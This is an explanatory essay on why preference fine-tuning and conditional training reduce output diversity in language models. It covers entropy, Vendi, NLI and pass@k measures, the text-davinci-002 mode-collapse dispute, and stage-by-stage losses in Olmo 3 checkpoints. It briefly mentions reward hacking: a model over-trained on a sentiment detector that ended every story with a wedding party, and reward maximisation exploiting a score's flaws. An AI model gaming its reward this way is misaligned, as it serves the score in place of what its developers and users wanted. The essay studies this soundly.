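# Output diversity under preference fine-tuning and under conditional training

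## The claim and the background it needs

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text and can write new text according to those probabilities. Developers first train it to imitate a large collection of text from the internet, and then usually train it further so that its answers suit the people who will use it. This further training tends to reduce variety, so that when someone repeats a request, the answers resemble one another more than the original model's did. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured this loss in a recent open model family, and earlier studies had reported it for summarisation, reasoning and open-ended writing.

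Korbak, Bowman and Perez argued in a February 2023 post, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, that conditional training avoids the problem. In this method, developers put a label before each sentence of the training text, "good" if the sentence satisfies some preference and "bad" if it does not. To generate text later, they supply the label "good" and let the model continue. The three wrote that conditional training "does not typically suffer from mode collapse". By their account, conditioning on a preference such as non-offensiveness lowers the entropy of the output but leaves "a diverse distribution imitating a particular (e.g. non-offensive) subset of webtext". Webtext is text collected from the internet, and entropy is a measure of unpredictability, defined exactly in the toy example below.

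The term "mode collapse" comes from image generation, where it described a common failure of generative adversarial networks. In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, the pseudonymous writer janus applied it to an OpenAI model that was drastically biased towards particular completions. janus first blamed training on human feedback, but corrected the post after learning that the model had probably not had that training. A model trained to stop writing insults also loses some variety, but that loss is intended. Mode collapse should therefore mean only the loss of acceptable outputs that the intended distribution contains.

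The 2023 claim is one of several listed reasons why conditional training might be safer than reward maximisation in more capable systems. It illustrates the broader point that a model trained this way does not maximise a score and is therefore less likely to exploit the score's flaws. The authors asked readers to treat such conclusions as hypotheses, for which their experiments gave some, mostly inconclusive, evidence. The experiments are in a paper by Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) with the same title as the post. They trained models of 124 million parameters, very small even then, and found somewhat lower diversity under conditional training than under ordinary pretraining. They also tried reinforcement learning, but left those runs out because the results did not match supervised fine-tuning. The paper therefore does not compare diversity under conditional training with diversity under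 reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is the comparison that makes the claim interesting.

### Probabilities, sampling and entropy

Models work with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the opening "So long and thanks for", a model in an illustration by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, assigns probability 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To write, the program draws one token at random with those odds, appends it and repeats the step with the longer text. This is sampling. Multiplying the probabilities along the way gives the probability of the whole text:

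p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

A language model is therefore a probability distribution over all possible texts, even though it produces them a token at a time.

Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters to make the texts in the training collection as probable as possible. The result, before any fine-tuning on instructions or preferences, is the base model. It imitates webtext in general, so its outputs are varied, but they can also include insults, falsehoods, private addresses and buggy code.

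Entropy puts a number on that variety. The surprise of an output with probability p is log₂(1/p) bits: one bit for a probability of one half, two bits for a quarter, none for a certainty. Entropy is the average surprise over the model's own samples,

H = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)).

Suppose a prompt has only five possible continuations, A to E, and only E is offensive. The reward in the last column measures how well each continuation satisfies the preference against offensive text.

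| Continuation | Base probability | Surprise (bits) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 1.32 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.25 | 2.00 | 0.95 |
| C | 0.15 | 2.74 | 0.99 |
| D | 0.10 | 3.32 | 0.92 |
| E (offensive) | 0.10 | 3.32 | 0.10 |

Weighting each surprise by its probability and adding the results gives an entropy of 0.53 + 0.50 + 0.41 + 0.33 + 0.33 = 2.10 bits. Five equally likely continuations would have 2.32 bits, and a single certain one would have zero. An entropy of 2.10 bits is equivalent to about 4.3 equally likely continuations, since 2^2.10 ≈ 4.3.

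C has the highest reward, but the base model writes another continuation more often. The rewards of the four acceptable continuations differ by at most 0.09, while E's reward is 0.80 below the lowest of them. A reader who only wants to avoid insults has a strong reason to drop E and hardly any reason to prefer C to A.

### Rewards and the methods that use them

Korbak, Shi and colleagues computed rewards with a classifier of toxic comments for one task, a detector of personal information for another, and an automatic checker that counts violations of the Python style guide for the third. Rewards can also come from a model trained to predict human judgements.

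*Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in three steps. People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. Developers fit a reward model whose scores predict those choices, then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own samples. Training makes a sample more likely if it received a high reward and less likely if it received a low one. RLHF usually subtracts a penalty from the reward for moving away from the base model. The size of the move is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another.

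Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places both methods under the wider heading of preference fine-tuning and remarks that people often say "RLHF" when they mean any of several overlapping techniques.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's answer, for instance by running code against tests or comparing a number with the known solution. Developers now often use these methods in sequence. The developers of Olmo 3, the model family that Karouzos and colleagues studied, start with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then use DPO, and finish with RLVR without a KL penalty.

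Conditional training uses the reward only to sort text. Developers score each sentence or line of code and put a special symbol, called a control token, in front of it. The token is "good" if the score reaches a chosen threshold and "bad" otherwise. The model then trains on all the labelled text with the ordinary pretraining objective, so it learns from the bad sentences too. To generate text, the model continues from the "good" token. In the toy example, any threshold above 0.10 and up to 0.90 would label A, B, C and D "good" and E "bad". Korbak, Shi and colleagues tested this procedure from the start of pretraining and as a later fine-tuning step.

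### The argument

The post compresses its reasoning into two sentences. Written out, it has three premises:

1. Training a model to maximise a reward concentrates its output on the few texts that score highest.
2. Conditional training teaches the model the distribution of text given that the text satisfies the preference.
3. Webtext that satisfies the preference is itself diverse.

If all of this holds and the trained model comes close to its target distribution, then samples drawn after the "good" token stay diverse. The post doesn't state the last condition, though the word "typically" partly allows for it.

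The premise about maximisation comes from Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They point out that the plain reinforcement learning objective, the average reward of the model's samples, has no term that rewards variety. Any probability on a lower-scoring text reduces the average, so the optimum is a model that writes only the highest-scoring text, or only the tied texts if several share the top score. In the toy example it would write only C, although B scores just 0.04 less. Even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and C really were the best continuation, people would still not want a model that could write only C.

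In the same paper, Korbak, Perez and Buckley credit the KL penalty, which RLHF normally includes, with preserving the base model's fluency and diversity. So the result about pure maximisation is not enough to support an argument against RLHF as people practise it.

For the premise about conditional training, the plainest case is a preference that a text either meets or fails. Korbak, Perez and Buckley take a dialogue system that must never curse. Its target distribution gives every text with a curse probability zero and leaves the others with their old probabilities, rescaled so that they sum to one. Applied to the toy example, this removes E, and A remains four times as likely as D, as it was in the base model. In his thesis Korbak writes the target of conditional training in a form that also covers uncertain labels:

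p(x | good) ∝ p(x) · p(good | x)

Here p(x) is the distribution of internet text, p(good | x) is the probability that the scorer labels text x "good", and the sign ∝ means "equal up to rescaling". The reward affects the result only through the label, so once a text is labeled "good", a higher score does not make it more likely.

However, both approaches can be seen as conditioning. Korbak's thesis treats RLHF with a KL penalty this way in the limit where training reaches its optimum. The 2023 post accepts that RLHF can be seen this way but objects that it leaves unclear what the model is conditioned on. The dispute is then about which condition each method imposes and how closely real training runs approach their targets.

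The premise about webtext is about data, not training, and the post asserts it without measuring it. Whether it is true can also depend on the preference. Text without insults and code that follows a style guide are subsets of different collections, and the argument does not guarantee that the text satisfying every preference is varied.

### Why lost diversity matters

When a request has only one right answer, a model that always gives it is working correctly. Korbak, Perez and Buckley concede that in translation or summarisation one might care only about the single best output, but they argue that a full distribution is useful even then. The spread of a model's answers indicates how uncertain it is, and methods that use the whole distribution can do better than taking the single most probable output, which is often poor.

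Self-consistency samples many solutions to a problem and takes the most common answer. Another approach counts a problem as solved if any of k sampled solutions succeeds, which makes sense when a program can test each one. A model that solves a problem one time in five has a 97 per cent chance of at least one success in sixteen independent samples, but extra samples don't help a model that always gives the same wrong solution.

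In creative work, the harm can spread beyond a single user, because thousands of writers who consult the same model may end up with much the same story, even if each is content with it. Karouzos and colleagues cite experiments in which writing with a language model's help reduced the diversity of what people wrote, and others in which brainstorming with ChatGPT led people to produce ideas less distinct in meaning. On contested questions, narrow output can also hide the fact that people disagree. RLHF with a single reward combines many people's judgements into one score, and Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier work in which this amplified majority preferences to near-total dominance.

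## What output diversity is and how it is measured

Diversity is a property of a set of outputs, so its measurement depends on how the set was collected. Researchers can give a model the same prompt many times and compare the answers, or give it many different prompts and compare one answer to each. The two methods can give different results. For example, a model that turns every answer into a bulleted list with a cheerful closing line has little variety across prompts, but it may still give ten different lists when someone asks ten times for a holiday destination.

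Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured variety both within and across prompts. RLHF reduced both kinds in summarisation but made no meaningful difference in instruction following, according to the summary of that work in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026). The 2023 claim about conditional training concerns the range of texts a model can write from a given starting point, so variety among repeated answers to one prompt is the more relevant measure.

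Answers to one prompt can also differ in wording, meaning, or both. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) illustrates this with two sets of replies to someone who asks what they missed in the first twenty minutes. In one set, the replies range from "pretty much everything" to "nothing, really" and "why do you even care?" In the other, five differently worded replies all mean "not much". Both sets have lexical diversity, but only the first has much semantic diversity. Karouzos and colleagues found that lexical diversity in Olmo 3 could rise while semantic diversity fell.

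### Measures that use the model's probabilities

Token entropy is the entropy of the model's distribution over the next token. For the four continuations of "So long and thanks for", it is 1.75 bits. Sequence entropy is the entropy of the model's distribution over whole texts. It equals the sum of the token entropies along a text, averaged over the texts the model writes. There are too many possible texts to list, so researchers estimate sequence entropy by sampling texts from the model and averaging their negative log-probabilities.

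Sequence entropy tends to grow with length. Dividing it by the average number of tokens and raising 2 to the result gives the branching factor, the effective number of choices per token:

branching factor = 2^(sequence entropy / number of tokens)

The single step above has a branching factor of about 3.4. A value close to 1 does not necessarily mean that diversity has collapsed, because the choices multiply across tokens. For example, a branching factor of 1.2 at each of 100 tokens is equivalent to about 80 million equally likely texts.

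Neither quantity measures meaning. If a model spreads its probability across synonyms at every step, its entropy is high even when all its stories have the same plot. Another model might choose among a thousand plots in its first few tokens and then write each story almost deterministically, so its average token entropy would be low although its stories differ greatly. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes the diversity of token predictions from the diversity of finished outputs, and finds that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based fine-tuning affect them differently.

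Papers sometimes report perplexity, a related quantity, as a measure of diversity. Perplexity is higher when a model assigns lower probability to text that someone else wrote. Tevet and Berant point out that a model choosing uniformly from its whole vocabulary would produce extremely diverse nonsense and have very high perplexity.

### Measures that compare finished texts

The remaining measures need only a set of samples, so researchers can apply them to models whose probabilities they cannot see. The simplest count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in the set divided by the total number of n-grams. Longer texts score lower because they reuse common words more often.

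Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) tries to correct for this. With U different n-grams among T in total, and a vocabulary of size V,

EAD = U / (V · (1 − ((V − 1)/V)^T))

The denominator is the expected number of distinct items in T random draws from V equally likely ones. Karouzos and colleagues set V to the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) raises that number to the power n, so the two papers' results are not quite on the same scale. The correction is modest. For 15,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, the denominator is about 13,900 instead of 15,000, which raises the score by 8 per cent. Real text repeats "the" and "of" far more than random draws would, so longer texts can still have a lower EAD.

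BLEU scores a machine translation by the n-grams it shares with a reference translation. Self-BLEU scores each output in a set the same way, using the other outputs as references, so a high score means low diversity. Like distinct-n and EAD, Self-BLEU doesn't detect when outputs have the same meaning but different wording.

To get closer to meaning, researchers use embeddings. A neural network turns each text into a vector, ideally so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Karouzos and colleagues average the distance over all pairs of K outputs and label the result SBERT, after the Sentence-BERT family of embedding models:

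D = 1 − average of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all pairs i < j

An average over pairs can't distinguish a set with one dominant idea and a few unusual ones from a set of mild variations.

The Vendi score uses the same cosines but expresses the result as an effective number of different outputs. Dividing the K × K matrix of cosines by K gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λᵢ sum to 1, and the score is exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ). It equals 1 if all the outputs are identical and K if their embeddings are all perpendicular to one another. The Vendi score and the mean distance share any errors in the embedding, so, as Karouzos and colleagues note, agreement between them does not independently confirm either.

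Karouzos and colleagues' fourth measure is how much the outputs contradict each other. They use a natural language inference (NLI) classifier, which estimates whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. For each pair of outputs, they subtract the probability of contradiction from the probability of entailment and average the result over both orders. The score is 1 minus the mean over all pairs. A score of 0 means that the outputs all entail each other, 1 means that they are logically neutral, and anything higher means that contradictions outweigh entailments. The classifier was trained on single sentences, so they match the sentences of longer outputs by position, which is crude. A high score on a political question could reflect either a range of views or incoherence, and they could not tell which.

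### Four outputs, two ideas

Suppose someone prompts a model four times for a metaphor about time, and it outputs "Time is a river" twice and "Time is a thief" twice. Assume an ideal embedding, which gives identical meanings a cosine similarity of 1 and the two different metaphors a cosine similarity of 0. Of the six pairs of outputs, two have distance 0 and four have distance 1, so the mean distance is 4/6, or 0.67. The matrix for the Vendi score has eigenvalues ½, ½, 0 and 0, so the score is exp(ln 2) = 2. Half the outputs have each meaning, so the entropy over meanings is 1 bit.

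If the model then rewords each output, the river becomes "Hours flow like water" and "Days drift slowly downstream", and the thief becomes "Minutes steal our youth" and "Years rob everyone quietly". No word occurs twice in the new set, but it still contains only two ideas.

| Measure | Two identical pairs | After rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-1 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Self-BLEU (high means similar) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
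| Entropy over exact texts | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Entropy over meanings | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Mean distance, ideal embedding | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Vendi score, ideal embedding | 2 | 2 |
| NLI diversity, ideal classifier | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The first three measures moved to their maximum diversity, and the others stayed where they were.

Real embeddings give answers to the same prompt a cosine well above 0 even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, compared answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as a river and a thief. The median cosine was 0.70 when a language model sorted the answers by idea and 0.72 when a clustering algorithm did. Answers to different prompts had a median of about 0.11, so much of the similarity between two answers to the same prompt comes from their shared topic and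 format. If the cosine between different ideas in the example is 0.70 instead of 0, the mean distance falls from 0.67 to 0.20 and the Vendi score from 2 to about 1.5, though the set still contains two equally common ideas. An embedding score therefore needs a comparison, such as the base model's score on the same prompts.

### Counting successes on checkable tasks

The chance that at least one of k samples is correct is called pass@k. From n samples with c correct ones, the usual estimate is

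pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 4 correct answers among 16 samples, pass@4 is about 0.73.

*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) treats pass@k with k above 1 as a measure of diversity. Varied attempts can raise this score even when average accuracy stays the same. For example, a model that succeeds half the time on every problem has a pass@1 of 0.50, as does a model that always solves the same half of the problems and never solves the rest. But the first model has a pass@2 of 0.75, while the second stays at 0.50. Pass@k also depends on ability, so a model that writes the same correct solution every time has a perfect score and no diversity.

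*Outcome-based Exploration* also reports diff@k, the number of different final answers among k samples. It counts them separately for questions that the model has not yet solved, where repeating a wrong answer wastes the sample. Neither count distinguishes solutions that reach the same answer in different ways.

Measuring diversity among only the correct outputs helps identify mode collapse. Karouzos and colleagues compute the mean embedding distance twice, once over all the outputs and once over the correct ones. If only the first distance falls after training, the model has mainly stopped making varied mistakes. If the second falls too, the model has lost acceptable outputs.

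### Fidelity and evenness

A model can be diverse enough by one standard and not by another, even when the measurement is the same. One standard is fidelity, which requires the acceptable outputs to keep the proportions they had in the base model. The other is evenness, which requires all acceptable outputs to be about equally likely.

Conditioning meets the standard of fidelity by definition. In the toy example with five continuations, it leaves A, B, C and D with probabilities of 0.44, 0.28, 0.17 and 0.11. The entropy is 1.82 bits, slightly less than the 2 bits of four equally likely continuations.

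The shortfall can be much larger. Suppose the base model had given A a probability of 0.87, E 0.10, and B, C and D 0.01 each. Conditioning would again remove E and preserve the proportions among the other four, so A would come up 29 times out of 30. The entropy would be 0.26 bits, equivalent to 1.2 equally likely continuations. This model would be of little use to somebody who wanted four ideas, even though it matches the conditional distribution exactly.

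Skobelev and colleagues measure diversity against a target. Their starting point is the collision probability, the chance that two independent samples are the same:

C(p) = Σ p(x)²

The inverse of the collision probability, 1/C, is another measure of the effective number of outputs. The collision ratio R is the model's collision probability divided by the target's. The model repeats itself more than the target does when R is above 1, and less when R is below 1. The table applies this ratio to the original toy example, with the conditional distribution as the target.

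| Model | A | B | C | D | Effective number | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional distribution | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Perfectly even | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Only the highest reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Proportions reversed | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 3.2 | 1.0 |

The even model is too diverse by the standard of fidelity. The last row shows a limit of the ratio, because a model can have exactly the right amount of variety but have it in the wrong places.

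A model close to its target distribution does, however, have roughly the right amount of diversity. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the gap between the two collision probabilities is at most the square root of the forward KL divergence in natural-logarithm units, so a divergence of 0.01 allows a gap of at most 0.1. This matters for conditional training because ordinary pretraining also works by reducing that divergence. If the model gets close enough to the conditional distribution, which the theorem doesn't guarantee, it can't be much less diverse than that distribution.

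The same researchers also compared the answers of four small instruction-tuned models with those of people in three large social surveys. Three of the models had median collision ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, above the target of 1, so their answers were too uniform. On programming problems, where the comparison was with human solutions, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were too varied and others too uniform. Enough further fine-tuning on the human data moved the medians towards 1 from both directions.

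Studies of uniformity often have no such target. In a 2025 paper on what they called an "Artificial Hivemind", Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and reported that the answers fell into two clusters, the river and the weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models a similar question and found the river in 80.5 per cent of 750 answers, with a long tail of rarer images. These answers would fail any test of evenness, but the river is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so a model that faithfully imitates people would use it often. Distinguishing collapse from accurate imitation would require a sample of human answers to the same prompt.

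### What else changes a score

Sampling settings can alter diversity without changing the model. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1, so a temperature below 1 favours tokens that were already likely. If each continuation in the toy example were a single token, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.6 would raise A from 0.40 to 0.54 and cut the entropy from 2.10 to 1.77 bits. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.8, it would keep A, B and C and discard D and the offensive E. Either setting can change the proportions that conditioning is supposed to preserve.

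Karouzos and colleagues sampled from all their models at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. The base model has different recommended settings, so they measured how much this choice affected its diversity. Its embedding diversity was 11 per cent lower than at the recommended settings, its EAD was 18 per cent lower and its NLI diversity was 3 per cent lower. The differences between training stages were often several times larger.

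Length is harder to rule out in general. In the Olmo 3 study, answers to school mathematics problems averaged 137 words and answers to questions about common misconceptions averaged 142, but the second group had twice the embedding diversity, so length clearly didn't produce that difference. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded prompts to encourage originality, the median answer shrank to 74% of its former length under one wording and roughly tripled under another. They could rule out length only because the wording with the largest gain in diversity also produced the shortest answers.

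The number of samples limits how high several measures can go. With sixteen outputs, measured entropy can't exceed 4 bits and the Vendi score can't exceed 16. Small samples also tend to miss rare outputs. A continuation with a probability of 1 per cent will be absent from sixteen samples 85 per cent of the time, so a fine-tuned model could lose many such continuations without a study of this size detecting the loss. Mean distance between pairs is less sensitive to the number of samples, but rare outputs hardly affect it.

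Poor output quality can raise or lower a diversity score. Random words score very high on distinct-n, so a model that produces broken sentences may outscore one that writes well. Human raters tend to make the opposite error. In pilot experiments, Tevet and Berant found that people gave low diversity ratings to varied sets of poor answers. To correct for this, they had raters first judge the quality of one answer, then told them to ignore quality when rating diversity.

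### How well the measures match human judgement

Tevet and Berant tested diversity measures on sets of responses written by crowd workers, where each set held several responses to one context. Some sets varied in meaning and others did not, but all varied in wording. A good measure should separate the two kinds of set. Measures based on n-grams did poorly. Neural similarity models did better, and other people who rated each set's diversity did substantially better than any automatic measure.

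In a second test, a language model wrote the responses at different temperatures. Here the n-gram measures tracked the temperature well. Tevet and Berant concluded that temperature and similar settings mostly change the form of a text rather than its content, so raising the temperature may not restore lost ideas.

Newer embedding models and language-model judges have not settled how best to measure diversity. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) used the same human-written sets to test a measure based on how improbable each response is under a language model that has been given the others. This measure was between 3.7 and 21 per cent less accurate than the older Sentence-BERT measure at separating high-diversity sets from low-diversity ones. The paper also found a flaw in part of the test data. Some low-diversity sets there consist of paraphrases of one dramatic ending, which a model assigns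 a low probability however often it recurs, so a poor result on that part may reflect the data as much as the measure.

*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) found that, for sentences about everyday situations, measures of content were more reliable than measures of form. But its reference ratings came from a language model, because human ratings on that scale were too expensive. Schaeffer and colleagues object in general to using language models' ratings this way. Language models tend to prefer text that resembles their own, and the ratings vary with the wording of the instructions and with which model does the rating.

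*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) compared a language-model judge with people. Both usually found the outputs of the paper's new training method more diverse than those of a baseline. This is weak evidence that the judge assesses diversity as people do, because the average human preference for the new method never fell below one half on the 18 prompts for which the paper lists scores. A judge that always chose the new method would have agreed with people nearly as often. The paper also reports a high correlation between the judge's scores and the human scores, which is more informative, though the study was small.

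For fiction, *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) had three people rate sets of five stories for quality and diversity, using 30 prompts and three fine-tuning methods. Relative to the others, one method did worse in the human diversity ratings than in the automatic ones. The paper suggests that weak stories also lowered the raters' diversity scores, much as Tevet and Berant had seen. The paper's own learned measure of diversity matched the raters' ranking of the methods more closely than cosine distance did, but with only three methods, this could easily be due to chance.

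### What recent benchmarks count as different

A diversity benchmark needs a rule for when two answers count as the same, and recent benchmarks use different rules. NoveltyBench, which Zhang, Diddee and colleagues released in 2025, uses a classifier trained on human labels of which answers are equivalent. Schaeffer and colleagues report that the classifier reached an AUC of 0.81 on held-out labels, so it would rank a random pair of different answers as more distinct than a random pair of equivalent ones about 81 per cent of the time. This is far better than chance, but it leaves enough errors to make a comparison between two similar models less reliable.

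The Hivemind paper compared answers using embeddings and treated pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8 as converging. Schaeffer and colleagues found that between 20 and 32 per cent of pairs with different ideas also exceed that value. In the Hivemind paper, 61 per cent of pairs exceeded 0.8 under a sampling method meant to increase diversity. The models were therefore more uniform than the shared prompt alone would explain, but by a smaller margin than the paper's comparison with unrelated prompts suggested.

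Counting ideas and measuring distances can also lead to different conclusions about the same outputs. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery. Pooled across models, the effective number of dimensions over which the embeddings spread rose from 13.8 to 44.8. But when a language model assigned each answer to a core idea, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could easily be chance, and that model could not classify many of the more adventurous answers. NoveltyBench had likewise found that asking for novelty in the system prompt barely helped.

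## Mode collapse in fine-tuned models

Whether a fine-tuned model has collapsed depends on the distribution its developers wanted. In the toy example, removing the offensive continuation E and keeping the proportions of the others lowers the entropy from 2.10 to 1.82 bits. A fine-tuned model could also avoid E but give A a probability of 0.85, B 0.10, C 0.04 and D 0.01, which lowers the entropy to 0.78 bits. Removing E accounts for 0.28 of the 1.32 bits lost. The other 1.04 bits are mode collapse, because they come from acceptable continuations that the model now seldom writes. If the developers had wanted only the continuation with the highest reward, the same model would be too varied.

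Repetition within a single text is a separate fault from mode collapse. At low temperatures, base models often repeat the same few sentences until they reach the length limit. Ten such texts can still be about ten different topics, so the set can be varied even when each text is repetitive.

Mode collapse also differs from overconfidence. A model is overconfident if it gives its answers higher probabilities than its accuracy justifies, for example if it mistakenly gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.95 as the capital of Australia. Better knowledge would not fix a model that always suggests the same baby name, because a request for a name has no correct answer. The two faults can have a common cause, since any training that simply sharpens a model's existing preferences will raise its confidence in factual answers and reduce the variety of its suggestions.

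A model can also have a strong default without having lost the ability to produce alternatives. It may compare time to a river in nearly every answer but still give a cooking metaphor when asked for one. Repeated samples from the plain prompt can't show whether the alternatives are gone or just unused, so researchers have to ask for them explicitly.

### The dispute over text-davinci-002

janus's 2022 observations mixed several of these faults. They concerned text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model tuned to follow instructions, which janus compared with an older base model called davinci. Asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 kept replying in almost the same words that there was no one answer, and it gave many of the tokens probabilities above 99 per cent. Asked for a random number between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, where the base model's choices were fairly even apart from a slight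 preference for 42.

janus also tried to undo the effect. Raising the temperature to 1.4 changed little, and at 1.9 the text soon turned into nonsense, though it stayed close to the usual answer until then. When janus rewrote part of an answer and let the model continue, it often returned to the same final sentence. However, some prompts did restore variety. When the prompt imitated a session with a Python interpreter, the random numbers became fairly even, so the model could still produce them.

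Some of the examples were weaker than they first seemed. A reader who asked the question about bugs without any surrounding text found that about 38 per cent of answers began with "Yes" and about 36 per cent with the start of the evasive formula, so the answers were odd but had not collapsed into one. In another of janus's examples, a comic story about a lawyer hired by an AI system kept ending with the narrator walking out. The base model davinci later produced the same ending in six of ten attempts at a low temperature, which suggests that the prompt and the sampling settings explain much of the repetition.

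In November 2022, OpenAI published documentation saying that it had trained text-davinci-002 with supervised fine-tuning, which janus had mistaken for RLHF. This method involves no reinforcement learning. The model was trained on answers that people had written and on model samples that raters had scored seven out of seven. RLHF could still have contributed to the collapse indirectly, because the samples came from a mix of earlier models, and OpenAI did not say how it had trained those. If one of them had collapsed under RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have learned the same behavior from its samples.

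OpenAI trained the next model, text-davinci-003, with RLHF. When other researchers therefore repeated the random-number test on it in 2023, it did not settle on 97. Across four prompts, the base model did not consistently have higher entropy than the fine-tuned models, and on a fifth it had the lowest entropy of the three. The researchers knew of no strong argument why RLHF should cause more collapse than other fine-tuning, and they noted that its KL penalty limits how far the entropy can fall.

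Critics answered that this test measured the entropy of a single token, which reveals little about a whole poem. People who asked text-davinci-003 or ChatGPT for poetry kept getting cheerful rhyming verses even when they asked for something else. When two researchers requested 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT, over 90 per cent of the results were the same 25 jokes. In the most extreme case, an anecdote from OpenAI, a model trained too hard to score well on a positive-sentiment detector learned to end every story with a wedding party. The wording of those stories could still vary a great deal, so a token-level measure might well have missed the problem.

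Neither side could settle the question with these models, because the researchers did not control the training and, for most of the models, did not know what data OpenAI had used. ChatGPT had been through supervised fine-tuning as well as RLHF, so its 25 jokes don't show which of the two was responsible.

Another reply to janus questioned whether varied output is desirable. If a model assigns a claim an 80 per cent chance of being true, a user who asks about it wants to hear "probably" every time. Answering "yes" in 80 per cent of conversations and "no" in the rest would match the model's uncertainty exactly but be much less useful. On this view, developers intend low entropy on factual questions, and the base model's variety is a defect that people already suppress by lowering the temperature.

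This is a good answer for questions of fact, but it doesn't cover every case janus raised. The reply conceded that variety is useful when someone wants to choose among several drafts or take a majority vote, and that a model of that generation would probably be overconfident, answering "yes" every time instead of "probably". A request for a random number has no best answer, and raters who judge each answer on its own can't reward a model for spreading its numbers evenly over many conversations.

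### RLHF compared with supervised fine-tuning

Kirk and colleagues compared the two methods under known conditions. In summarisation, they found a loss of diversity relative to supervised fine-tuning, and Skobelev and colleagues note that this loss appeared on several lexical and semantic measures.

For summarisation, this is better evidence against RLHF than anything in the dispute over text-davinci-002. But this kind of comparison measures only the variety that RLHF removes beyond supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning may already have removed much of the base model's variety, and the comparison would not detect that loss. The null result in instruction following could therefore mean that both models are diverse or that both are equally narrow.

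### Where Olmo 3 lost its diversity

To find which stages of training reduce diversity, researchers need copies of the same model from before and after each stage. The developers of Olmo 3 released such copies, called checkpoints, and Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 of them, each with about 7 billion parameters. They used 15 tasks, ranging from summaries and programs to fiction and contested political questions. Most tasks had 500 prompts, and the researchers collected 16 answers to each prompt.

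The checkpoints belong to three lineages that start from the same base model. The Think models write out a chain of thought before they answer. They were trained with supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million examples from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, then with DPO and reinforcement learning. The Instruct models answer directly. They started from the Think model's supervised fine-tuning checkpoint and had a second round of supervised fine-tuning, on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, followed by DPO and reinforcement learning. The six RL-Zero models were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without supervised fine-tuning or DPO.

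The table shows how much semantic diversity changes at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks. Semantic diversity here is the mean embedding distance between answers to the same prompt, with the Think models' reasoning removed.

| Lineage | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
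| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct end up with about the same output diversity, roughly a third of the base model's. Both go through the same three kinds of training, but they lose diversity at different stages. Nearly all of Think's loss occurred during supervised fine-tuning. DPO reduced diversity more in Instruct than in Think, probably because Instruct had more diversity left at that point.

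The −38 for Instruct is a net figure that includes a recovery. Instruct was trained from the Think model after that model's supervised fine-tuning, which had already reduced diversity to 38 per cent of the base model's. A second round of supervised fine-tuning raised it to 62 per cent. Supervised fine-tuning therefore caused both the largest loss and the largest gain in the study, and the two rounds differed mainly in their data.

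Karouzos and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the small number of teachers. Two models with related training write similar answers, so a student that copies them learns a narrow distribution even if it copies them perfectly. They recommend drawing examples from more sources. This explanation fits the numbers, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of teachers. The Instruct data also omitted the reasoning and added examples of calling software functions, and retraining a collapsed model may have its own effects. A clean test would vary only the number of teachers.

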